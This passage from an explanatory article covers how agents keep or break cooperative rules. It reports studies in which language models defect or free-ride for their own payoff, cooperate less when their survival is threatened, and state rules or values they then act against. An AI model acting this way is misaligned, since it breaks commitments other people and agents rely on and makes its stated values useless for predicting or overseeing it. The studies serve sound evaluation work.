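*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes another approach, which gives GPT-4o examples of correct choices instead of rewards. The examples come from economists' formulas for two kinds of player, one purely self-interested and one with moral motives, in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. An inspector can check both the formulas and the examples. But the calculations assume fixed beliefs about what other players will do, so some of the "correct" choices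 could be wrong if those players behave differently.

### A test procedure

Whichever method the designers use, the other owners should see the finished agent in situations where keeping the rule is costly. Suppose they want to test whether the agent that reports robot B's needs at the charger is honest. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Define a breach before the test begins, such as any claim more than 10% above the true value. Decide whether small exaggerations count, and measure how often the agent exaggerates without the rule.
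2. Vary the temptation. Let a false claim gain B 3 points, then 30, then 300, and note where the agent gives way.
3. Vary the opponents. Include agents that always keep the rule, agents that always break it, copies of the agent itself and agents from other developers.
4. Vary the wording. Rephrase the instructions, swap the labels of the actions, and tell a different story with the same numbers.
5. Threaten the agent's survival, for instance by ending the run if its battery or score falls below a certain level.
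6. Ask the agent beforehand what the rule requires, and count how often it gives the right answer and then does something else.

The second step matters most for agents that trade a penalty against their own payoff. The fourth version of the Gemma model got 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting, so it did better by keeping the norm. If the payoff for defecting had been above 6, it would have done better by breaking the norm, even after the penalty. An inspector who tested the agent only at low stakes could miss this.

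The test also needs enough runs to catch rare breaches. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a breach, and a 4% chance of completing 30 without one. To detect a breach rate of 1% about as reliably as 30 runs detect a rate of 10%, the inspector would need about 300 runs. Three levels of temptation, four opponents, three wordings and two survival conditions make 72 combinations, or 21,600 runs at 300 each. That many runs is practical in simulation but not with a robot in a real corridor.

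### When keeping the rule costs something

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) carried out many of these steps in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, using nine language models in a simulation called MoralSim. Two players repeatedly play either a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, in which each decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits both. Each game has a neutral version and three versions with a moral issue. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival AI companies can gain customers by training on data that violates people's privacy. In the third, manufacturers can save money by making a household cleaner in a way that harms the environment.

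For example, if 100 new customers are available and both AI companies respect privacy, they get 50 each. If only one company violates privacy, it gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both do, watchdogs notice, only 60 customers sign up, and each company gets 30.

The instructions set no explicit goal. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the set-ups the run ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The researchers ran each of the 32 set-ups five times per model. A model's morality score is the share of rounds in which it cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money that it contributed. The survival column shows the share of dangerous rounds that the model survived in the moral versions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

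| Model | Reasoning model | Morality, neutral version (%) | Morality, moral versions (%) | Survival, moral versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8 | 76.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1 | 68.1 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 34.0 | 55.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9 | 48.7 | 72.0 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1 | 46.9 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 17.8 | 30.1 | 90.0 |
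| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6 | 22.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7 | 15.3 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.0 | 7.9 | 100 |

Every model behaved better when there was a moral issue, but none did so consistently. All of them scored lower when their survival was at stake, and the two that scored highest overall also most often failed to survive. The test puts cooperators at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a fixed opponent never returns a favour. Cooperation might have helped them in the long run against an opponent that responded to it.

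The models kept the rule most often in the contract version and least often in the privacy version. Breaking the contract harms the other player, while violating privacy harms people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the players are partners in the contract version and competitors in the other two. Either way, an agent that treats its partners fairly in a test may still treat outsiders badly, so a test should cover its treatment of both groups.

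The results also depend on what counts as keeping the rule. GPT-4o often contributed only part of its money in the public goods game, so its score dropped markedly when the researchers counted only full contributions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices followed its opponent's previous move more closely than any other model's. This behavior is acceptable under a rule to cooperate with cooperators, but it breaks a rule to report earnings truthfully whatever the partner does.

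Rephrasing the prompts made little difference. When the researchers tested three paraphrases of each of two set-ups on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the morality scores changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Changing the story had a much larger effect. GPT-4o scored 48 points higher in the moral versions than in the neutral one, and Curvo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the fishery to a shared house. An inspector who only rephrases the prompts will probably overestimate how stable an agent is.

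### Whether better reasoning makes agents more cooperative

Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes agents more selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. If all seven are in the same group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

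Each round, the agents also chose between two groups. In one, members got another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. With everyone in this group, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

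In the table, a free rider is an agent that pays in 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (%) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.52 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0 | 41.47 |
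| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.24 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.43 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.33 | 39.83 |

The five reasoning models, in the bottom rows, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. People in the original version of the experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The people relied mainly on punishment, while every language model preferred rewards. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's rules and wording.

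The agents' explanations mostly matched their conduct. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the explanations into categories, and groups that became more cooperative gave cooperative reasons far more often than groups that became less so. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But each agent gave its reasons along with its decision, so it could have made them up to fit. Asking an agent in advance is a harder test, because it can know the right answer and still act against it, as GPT-4o-mini did in Borah's experiment with a "king".

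The evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation is weaker than it looks in the table. At low reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed 9.28 tokens, and at high effort it contributed 12.57. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, and the high-effort agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had without any cooperation. Only punishment can push the average that low, because contributions increase the total and rewards move tokens from one agent to another.

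MoralSim's results are also inconclusive. Two of its three reasoning models had the lowest scores, but the third, o3-mini, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which both ran without extended reasoning. The fairest comparison is probably between the two DeepSeek models, which share a base model. The one with reasoning scored 15.3% and the other 22.7%, a small gap compared with the differences between developers' models.

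In 2026, however, the reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 kept Borah's shared pool going among equals but did much worse with a king. What agents reason about also seems to matter, since those Yuan and colleagues tested the same year gained far more from working out a division for the whole group than from predicting each other's harvests.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. In a shared pool, an agent that takes too much soon suffers for it, so careful reasoning can lead even a selfish agent to hold back. In the public goods game, an agent with a new label every round can free-ride without getting a bad reputation, and a king can empty the pool before anyone can stop it. Better reasoning may just help an agent work out what benefits it. If so, reasoning would make agents more cooperative where cooperation is in their interest and less cooperative where it isn't, unless their training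 or instructions direct them to reason about the group. The studies used different models and games, so this is a guess. A better test would give the same models both kinds of game, with and without reasoning.

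## Predicting what an agent will do from the rule it follows

Test results show how often another firm's robot follows its rule, but a robot that meets it in a corridor still has to use those results to decide whether to go or wait.

A known commitment can narrow the prediction in three ways. It may forbid certain acts. If robot B needs 30 minutes of charging and never claims more than it needs, the others know it will claim 30 minutes or less. A commitment may also rank acts, as "the more urgent errand goes first" does, so an observer who knows how urgent both errands are can predict a single act. Or it may give some weight to other agents' payoffs, in which case the observer has to calculate which act is best under those weights. This works even in situations no rule covers, but only if the observer knows what each outcome is worth to everyone.

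A commitment also spares the observer circular reasoning. A selfish robot at the passage should go if it expects the other to wait, and wait if it expects the other to go, so an observer must work out what the robot expects before predicting its move. If a robot follows the rule "the robot on the right goes", its move depends on the robots' positions, regardless of what it expects the other to do.

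Besides the rule and the facts as the other robot sees them, the observer needs to know whether that robot can comply. A robot with worn brakes may apply the rule correctly and still slide into the passage.

### How sure a robot must be before it goes

Let q be the probability that the other robot waits. A robot that goes gets 3 points if the other waits and loses 10 if it doesn't, so on average it gets

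3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10.

A robot that waits gets nothing if the other waits too and 2 points if the other goes, so it averages 2 − 2q points. Going is better when 13q − 10 is greater than 2 − 2q, which happens when q is above 0.8. A worse crash would raise that threshold. If each robot lost 100 points in a crash instead of 10, q would have to be above 0.97.

Now suppose the two firms have agreed that the robot with the lower battery goes first. The first robot's battery is lower, so the second should wait. The second robot obeys its own reading of the rule 95% of the time, but it misjudges which battery is lower 20% of the time. It waits if it reads the batteries correctly and obeys, or if it misreads them, concludes that it should go, and then fails to do so:

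q = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77.

This is below 0.8, so the first robot should still wait, even though the rule gives it priority. Going would earn it 0.01 points on average, and waiting earns 0.46.

Better perception would help, because q rises above 0.8 once the second robot misreads the batteries less than one time in six. Perfect obedience wouldn't be enough. If the second robot always obeyed its reading, q would be exactly 0.8, and going would be no better than waiting. Because the first robot is cautious, both robots stand still in 77% of these meetings.

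The first robot would do much better if it could predict when the second would misread the batteries. Suppose the second robot makes these errors because it compares percentages of charge, while the agreement is based on minutes of running time, and the two measures disagree in a fifth of these meetings. If the first robot knows this and both charge levels, it can work out which conclusion the second will reach. When the second gets it right, it waits with probability 0.95, so the first should go and averages 2.35 points. When the second gets it wrong, the first should wait and averages 1.90. The first robot's average over all these meetings is then 2.26 points, almost five times what it earns without this knowledge.

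### Weighing another agent's payoff

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) as a measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff against their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, apply it to drivers and write it as an angle, φ. An agent with angle φ chooses the act with the highest value of

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

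At 0° the agent is egoistic and counts only its own reward. At 45° it is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° it is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° it is competitive and tries to get as far ahead of the other as it can.

At the charger, suppose B could give 10 of its minutes to A. B would lose 10 points and A would gain 30, so B would do it only if 30 sin φ is greater than 10 cos φ, which means tan φ is above 1/3 and φ is above about 18°. If A gave 10 minutes to B, A would lose 30 points and B would gain 10, so A's angle would have to be above about 72°. If both agents are prosocial, then, only B would give up the time.

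The angle is less useful for predicting what a robot will do at the passage. Any robot with an angle between 0° and 90° does best to wait if the other goes and to go if the other waits. Below 45° it prefers to go first, and above 45° it prefers to give way, so two very altruistic robots might each wait for the other. An altruistic robot also has to be surer that the other will wait before it goes, because it counts the other robot's loss in a crash. The threshold of 0.8 rises to 0.83 at 45° and 0.87 at 90°.

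Schwarting and colleagues tested whether SVO helps predict what human drivers do when a car joins a busy motorway and a driver in the next lane may or may not open a gap. They used recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 and modelled each merge as a game in which each driver makes the best reply to the others, given that driver's own SVO angle. They estimated the angles from the cars' movements. The table gives the squared error in predicted position over 92 merges, relative to a simple method that treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

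| Method of prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with a fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25% improvement, compares the last method with the first. The improvement is about 20% over the game between selfish drivers, which is a fairer test of what the angle adds. Because these are squared errors, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13% from the baseline.

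Some of the gain comes from letting the angle change within seconds. In one merge, the driver in the next lane looked egoistic at first and left no room, looked prosocial while dropping back, and then egoistic again once the other car was in. An angle that changes this quickly is hardly a commitment, and may only show that the driver is yielding at the moment. The fixed angle is better evidence of a disposition and accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the selfish game, but even it could differ from one merge to the next. Drivers who were merging also tended to be more competitive than those who weren't, which suggests that the angle depends on the situation as well as the person.

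Other researchers have since used SVO to design the autonomous car's own behaviour. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the car an angle between 0° and 90° so that it yields to pedestrians when necessary, and *RACE-SM* (2024) builds SVO into the rewards of a car learning to join a motorway. Work on prediction has also continued. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) combines a driver's angle with weights for their personal goals to model whether they will let another car in. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) also tries to infer whether drivers intend to yield.

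There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these predictions. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that people's angles vary widely. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) concludes that relying on human drivers' altruism is unsafe because their angles are unknown, so autonomous cars should provide the cooperation themselves. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the more basic problem that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it is hard to say whether it counts as "own reward" or "other's reward". Researchers also still lack a measure of social preference that works across driving situations. Robots, unlike human drivers, could announce their angles, but other agents would need proof that the announcements were true.

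### Duties as limits on what others will do

A car can sometimes plan for the worst case within the limits of what another driver will do, without needing to predict the driver's exact actions. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present a model of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the self-driving technology company Mobileye.

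RSS interprets the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. No driver can guard against everything, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Drivers instead make assumptions about the worst that others might reasonably do. The model turns these assumptions into mathematics, based on five rules:

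1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car has to keep a safe distance of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B.

Here v is the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a in the meantime, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. (If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.)

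Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The rear car responds in half a second, with a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². If the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 29 metres. If it might brake at 10 m/s², the distance is about 34 metres. With no limit, the front car could stop instantly, and the rear car would have to stay 54 metres back.

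The value of B is a prediction about the other driver, and the safety guarantee depends on it. If the rear car keeps 29 metres back and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops 5 metres sooner than expected, and the rear car may hit it. A car can't inspect another car's brakes, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. A higher value covers more cases but slows traffic, so choosing one means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

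If all cars respect the limits and respond as RSS requires when a distance becomes unsafe, they don't collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by hand, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for movement along the road. The argument works because each car can consider every other car separately and then obey the strictest limit that results. Adding a duty could invalidate the argument, even if the duty is meant to help other drivers. For example, a duty to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind could conflict with braking for the car in front, and each car would then have to consider all its neighbours together.

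In this model, an agent may rely on others to do their duty, but only up to a point. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing because her light is red. An approaching car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, even though its light is green. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Robots at the passage could use the same combination. The one with priority may set off assuming that the other will wait, but it must stop if it finds the other already inside.

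The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has turned this approach into an industry standard. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. An overview from that January (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible behaviour with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Most of the assumptions are limits on movement, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, how fast a cyclist alongside might move sideways, or how long the driver behind might take to respond.

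The standard allows for road users who break traffic law. Its junction scenario includes road users who ignore the right of way, and its crossing scenario includes pedestrians who walk against the signal. Few regulators had set such limits by early 2022. IEEE's overview cites a German regulation that lets automated cars assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², the figure used to calculate the 34 metres in the example.

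Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) have since used the standard's method to derive limits for particular driving scenarios. IEEE's working group has completed a guide to choosing and validating the values, and an amendment to the standard. The standard doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. It doesn't cover errors of perception or prediction, so a developer has to deal separately with a car that misjudges how far away a cyclist is.

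### Stated values and actual choices in language models

An observer could try to predict a language model's conduct from the principles its developer publishes for it, or from the model's own account of its values. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics to compare what a model says with what it chooses. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists earlier studies that found the two often differ.

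*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between claimed and chosen values in ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models filled in a standard psychological questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, then answered multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each of the four options served a different value. The correlation between the values a model claimed and those it chose averaged 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For 47 people who took similar tests, it was 0.41.

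Yet the models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. In this test, a rival developer's model predicted a model's choices much better than that model's own questionnaire answers did. But the correlations only compare how often the models favoured each value overall, so the models may still have disagreed on many individual questions. The options could also explain some of the agreement, since GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote them and options serving some values may have been better advice. The people's average choices matched the models' just as closely, even though individuals differed widely.

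When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked for the option that best reflected it, four of the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell slightly, by at most 6.6 percentage points, when the models were asked to act as a person who held the value. An instruction to serve one particular value therefore seems to predict a model's choices better than a general profile of its values.

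Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. They compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values in 24 models. They got the stated ranking by asking each model which of two values mattered more, and the revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Earlier researchers had drawn the values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

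When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value every time, the correlation between the ranking from its stated values and the ranking from its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let it answer questions about its values by saying that two values were equal or that it depended, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7, so the model's firm statements predicted its choices fairly well. More capable models tended to show a closer match under this method. But the models gave noncommittal answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about their values. When they could decline to choose in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices were left to rank.

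"It depends" is often the right answer to a moral question, but an observer can't use it to predict what an agent will do. When models were shown their own stated rankings of values before each dilemma, a few followed them more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed them less closely. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructions of this kind improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

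*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative. The models usually answered that reporting the crime was right, but predicted that people would often fail to report someone close to them. When asked "Do you report it?", they gave answers much closer to what they had called right than to what they had predicted of people. These answers are only statements, so they don't show that the models would act on their principles. In the fishery, the shared pool and MoralSim, where models had to act and face the results, they often did something other than what the rule required.

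A robot at the passage therefore can't determine q from the published principles of the model that controls the other robot. The principles may show what that model is supposed to consider, but often not which consideration takes priority when two conflict. For example, if they require a robot to serve its owner well and to be fair to others, they don't determine whether it waits. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 stress test that found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' specifications, and found that models trained on the same specification sometimes set different priorities.

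A narrow commitment such as "the lower battery goes first" is much more useful, provided someone has measured how often the robot keeps it in meetings of the same kind. If the first robot in the battery example assumed that the other would follow the rule, it would set q to 1 and go whenever it had the lower battery. The two robots would then crash in 23% of those meetings.

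## Inferring an agent's rule from its conduct

Often nobody has measured how reliably the other robot keeps its rule, so the first robot has to estimate the chance that the other will wait from its own past meetings. The usual tool is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, based on how probable the explanation was beforehand and how well it predicted the evidence.

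Suppose every robot in the building is either a rule-keeper or self-interested. When the agreed rule requires a robot to wait, a rule-keeper does so 95% of the time and a self-interested robot 20% of the time. The first robot has priority at the passage, doesn't know which kind of robot it is facing, and starts with even odds. It can reason as follows:

1. The chance that the other robot will wait is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575. This is below the 0.8 that the first robot needs before it goes, so it waits.
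2. The other robot waits too. A rule-keeper would have done this with probability 0.95, and a self-interested robot with probability 0.20.
3. The probability that the other robot is a rule-keeper is now (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.83.
4. The chance that it will wait next time is 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.82, which is just enough for the first robot to go.

Neither robot earned any points from that meeting, but the first robot can now expect 0.65 points if it goes at the next meeting and 0.36 if it waits. The table shows how its estimates change with further evidence.

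| What the first robot has seen | Probability of a rule-keeper | Predicted chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One wait | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Two waits | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Two waits, then one breach | 0.59 | 0.64 |

A single breach is stronger evidence of a robot's type than a single wait, because a self-interested robot is 16 times as likely as a rule-keeper to break the rule, while a rule-keeper is less than five times as likely as a self-interested robot to wait.

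The result depends heavily on the input figures. If self-interested robots actually waited 40% of the time, one wait would raise the probability that the other robot is a rule-keeper only to 0.70, and the predicted chance that it waits again to 0.79, so the first robot should hold back for at least one more meeting.

### Costly and costless evidence

The wait was informative because a self-interested robot would probably have gone. Suppose instead that the first robot was already halfway through the corridor each time the other one arrived. Going would have meant a crash, so a self-interested robot would have waited 90% of the time anyway. Three such waits raise the probability of a rule-keeper only from 0.50 to 0.54:

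0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.90³) = 0.54.

If the two robots then arrive together, so that the other robot could gain by breaking the rule, the predicted chance that it will wait is 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.61. Before it could safely go, the first robot would need to see the other wait 26 times when it had little to gain by breaking the rule, or once when waiting meant giving something up.

An observer should record what the other robot stood to gain from a breach, as well as whether it committed one. A long record of good conduct may contain almost no evidence about how the robot would act when it has much to gain from a breach. Even a robot that gives up a point by waiting may be self-interested, because it may expect to gain more later from being trusted.

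### Learning the norms of a group

A robot that enters an unfamiliar building may have to consider dozens of possible rules instead of two. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies the same kind of inference to 68 candidate norms. Its simulated agents eat apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. The norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

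A learning agent assumes that the other agents know and mostly follow one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate norm, it calculates how likely an observed action would be if that norm were in force, then updates the norm's probability. The most useful evidence is an action that seems to go against an agent's own interest, such as walking past a neighbour's apples, because self-interest alone doesn't explain it.

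In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions. On average, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the real norms by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. This implies that it accepted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real.

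Some of the false norms came from coincidence. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody moved when it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. It also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule, because it assessed each norm separately. One real norm required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4, mistaking a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that didn't exist. An observer at the passage could make the same mistake about a robot with worn brakes.

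Knowing the norms did help the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the group collected more total reward and far fewer apple fields dried up than when those agents followed none.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive when new agents gradually replace old ones. A ban on eating too many apples lasted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents eventually forgot all the obligations, even when they lived for 600. Only two of the six agents had each role, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from. Agents still unsure of the norms also changed which ones they followed every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through and gave others even less to learn from.

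Three agents that started without any norms also came to agree on some, though many of these served no purpose. The designers had made the agents want to comply with any norm they believed in, so a useless norm could persist once enough agents had inferred it.

Assuming that agents share norms makes learning fast, but robots with different owners may not share them. At the charger, A followed the greatest-total rule while B and C followed equal shares, so an observer would have had to infer each robot's rule separately.

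### Learning what one agent values

Some agents weigh several values instead of following one rule. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides learning these values into two parts. The observer first learns what each value means in practice from experts, who compare pairs of options and indicate how much better one serves that value. The observer then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value by watching what it does.

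In their example, a driver can take a short route through the city or a longer one on the motorway. On efficiency the city route scores −1.8 and the motorway −2.1. On sustainability they score −2.0 and −1.2, because traffic jams waste fuel. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets

- 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city route, and
- 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway.

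This driver takes the motorway, although it is the less efficient route and the driver values efficiency more. An observer who assumed that the driver cares most about the value the choice serves best would be wrong.

To find the weights, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's conduct. The program starts with a set of weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would behave, compares this with the real agent's behaviour, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

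They tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving as many people as possible at any risk. The program recovered the weights of six kinds of firefighter almost exactly. It also predicted which of two random action sequences a firefighter would prefer, with more than 99% accuracy.

The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who weighted sustainability, comfort and efficiency in ten different ways. The program learned to choose the same routes as every driver, but sometimes with the wrong weights. For a driver whose weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads also tended to use less fuel, so a driver who cared only about time often behaved like one who also cared about fuel.

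Even with these weights, the program predicted the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes 95% of the time. The mistake would matter more if saving time did not usually save fuel too. Suppose a new road is just as comfortable as the old one, saves 3 units of time and uses 10 more units of fuel. The driver would take it because they give fuel no weight. The program's weights give the change a score of 3 × 0.45 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.15, so the program would predict that the driver would stay on the old road.

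Both tests were also easier than real life. The simulated agents' decisions depended only on the listed values, combined by the same kind of formula the program assumed. The program also had access to their full decision policies, while a robot in a corridor sees only a sample of another agent's choices.

A robot could learn faster if it knew which combinations of values were common. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that groups people with similar values, using their stated choices between pairs of options. The method looks for a few clearly different value systems that still represent each group's members well, and the paper applies it to real data on choices between train journeys. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends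 the approach to tasks with a series of decisions, but tests it in artificial environments. A robot could use the groups' value systems as the candidate explanations in Bayes' theorem, instead of only "rule-keeper" and "self-interested".

### Choosing situations that separate motives

Different values can produce the same behaviour, as with the Shanghai drivers and the Gemma model that seems to have learned "cooperate" instead of "maximize the total payoff". To tell the possible motives apart, an observer needs a situation in which they lead to different choices, not more observations of the same kind.

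In this example, a person always receives 3 points and chooses how many points another person gets. The table shows what people with three different motives would choose, with the chooser's points listed first.

| Motive | 3 and 1, or 3 and 3? | 3 and 3, or 3 and 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the other person to do well | 3 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| Dislikes unequal payoffs | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Wants to come out ahead | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

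Neither question separates all three motives alone, but the two together do.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) used randomly generated choices of this kind to study how people infer each other's motives. Both people's payoffs ranged from 1 to 5, which allows 625 choices. Participants chose in some rounds and predicted another player's choices in others. The researchers modelled each prediction with Bayes' theorem, using a continuous range of weights on the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff and the inequality between them.

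This model matched people's predictions better than non-Bayesian models did, and better than over 15,000 models that sorted others into fixed types. People seem to track how selfish someone is, not just whether they are selfish. A robot could do the same, although the study tested how people make predictions, not which method predicts most accurately.

Most participants gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. Participants correctly expected others to be mainly self-interested. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers actually minded being ahead more. Starting odds based on intuition can therefore be wrong even when people predict other people, and a robot's designers may have worse intuitions about other firms' robots.

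*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* goes further by having the observer choose what to test. In this study, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) used the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of 1,000 and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The proposers were simulated people whose demands combined two numbers:

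demand = w × (demand based on values) + (1 − w) × (demand based on the norm).

The first number depends on how much the proposer values wealth compared with fairness. The second is the midpoint between the highest demand responders have accepted and the lowest they have refused. The weight w measures how much the proposer follows its own values instead of the norm.

Suppose responders have accepted 500 and refused 700, so the norm is 600, and the proposer now demands 640. It may be following only its own values, which call for 640. Or its values may call for 680, and it may be giving them and the norm equal weight. If the responder refuses the 640, the norm falls to 570, and the proposer's next demand will show which explanation is right. It will be 640 if the proposer follows only its own values, and 625 if it also weighs the norm.

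With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 different combinations of values and weights fitted a proposer's demands equally well. After ten rounds, the observer could identify a single combination in only 57.4% of cases. The researchers then tried two ways to reduce the ambiguity.

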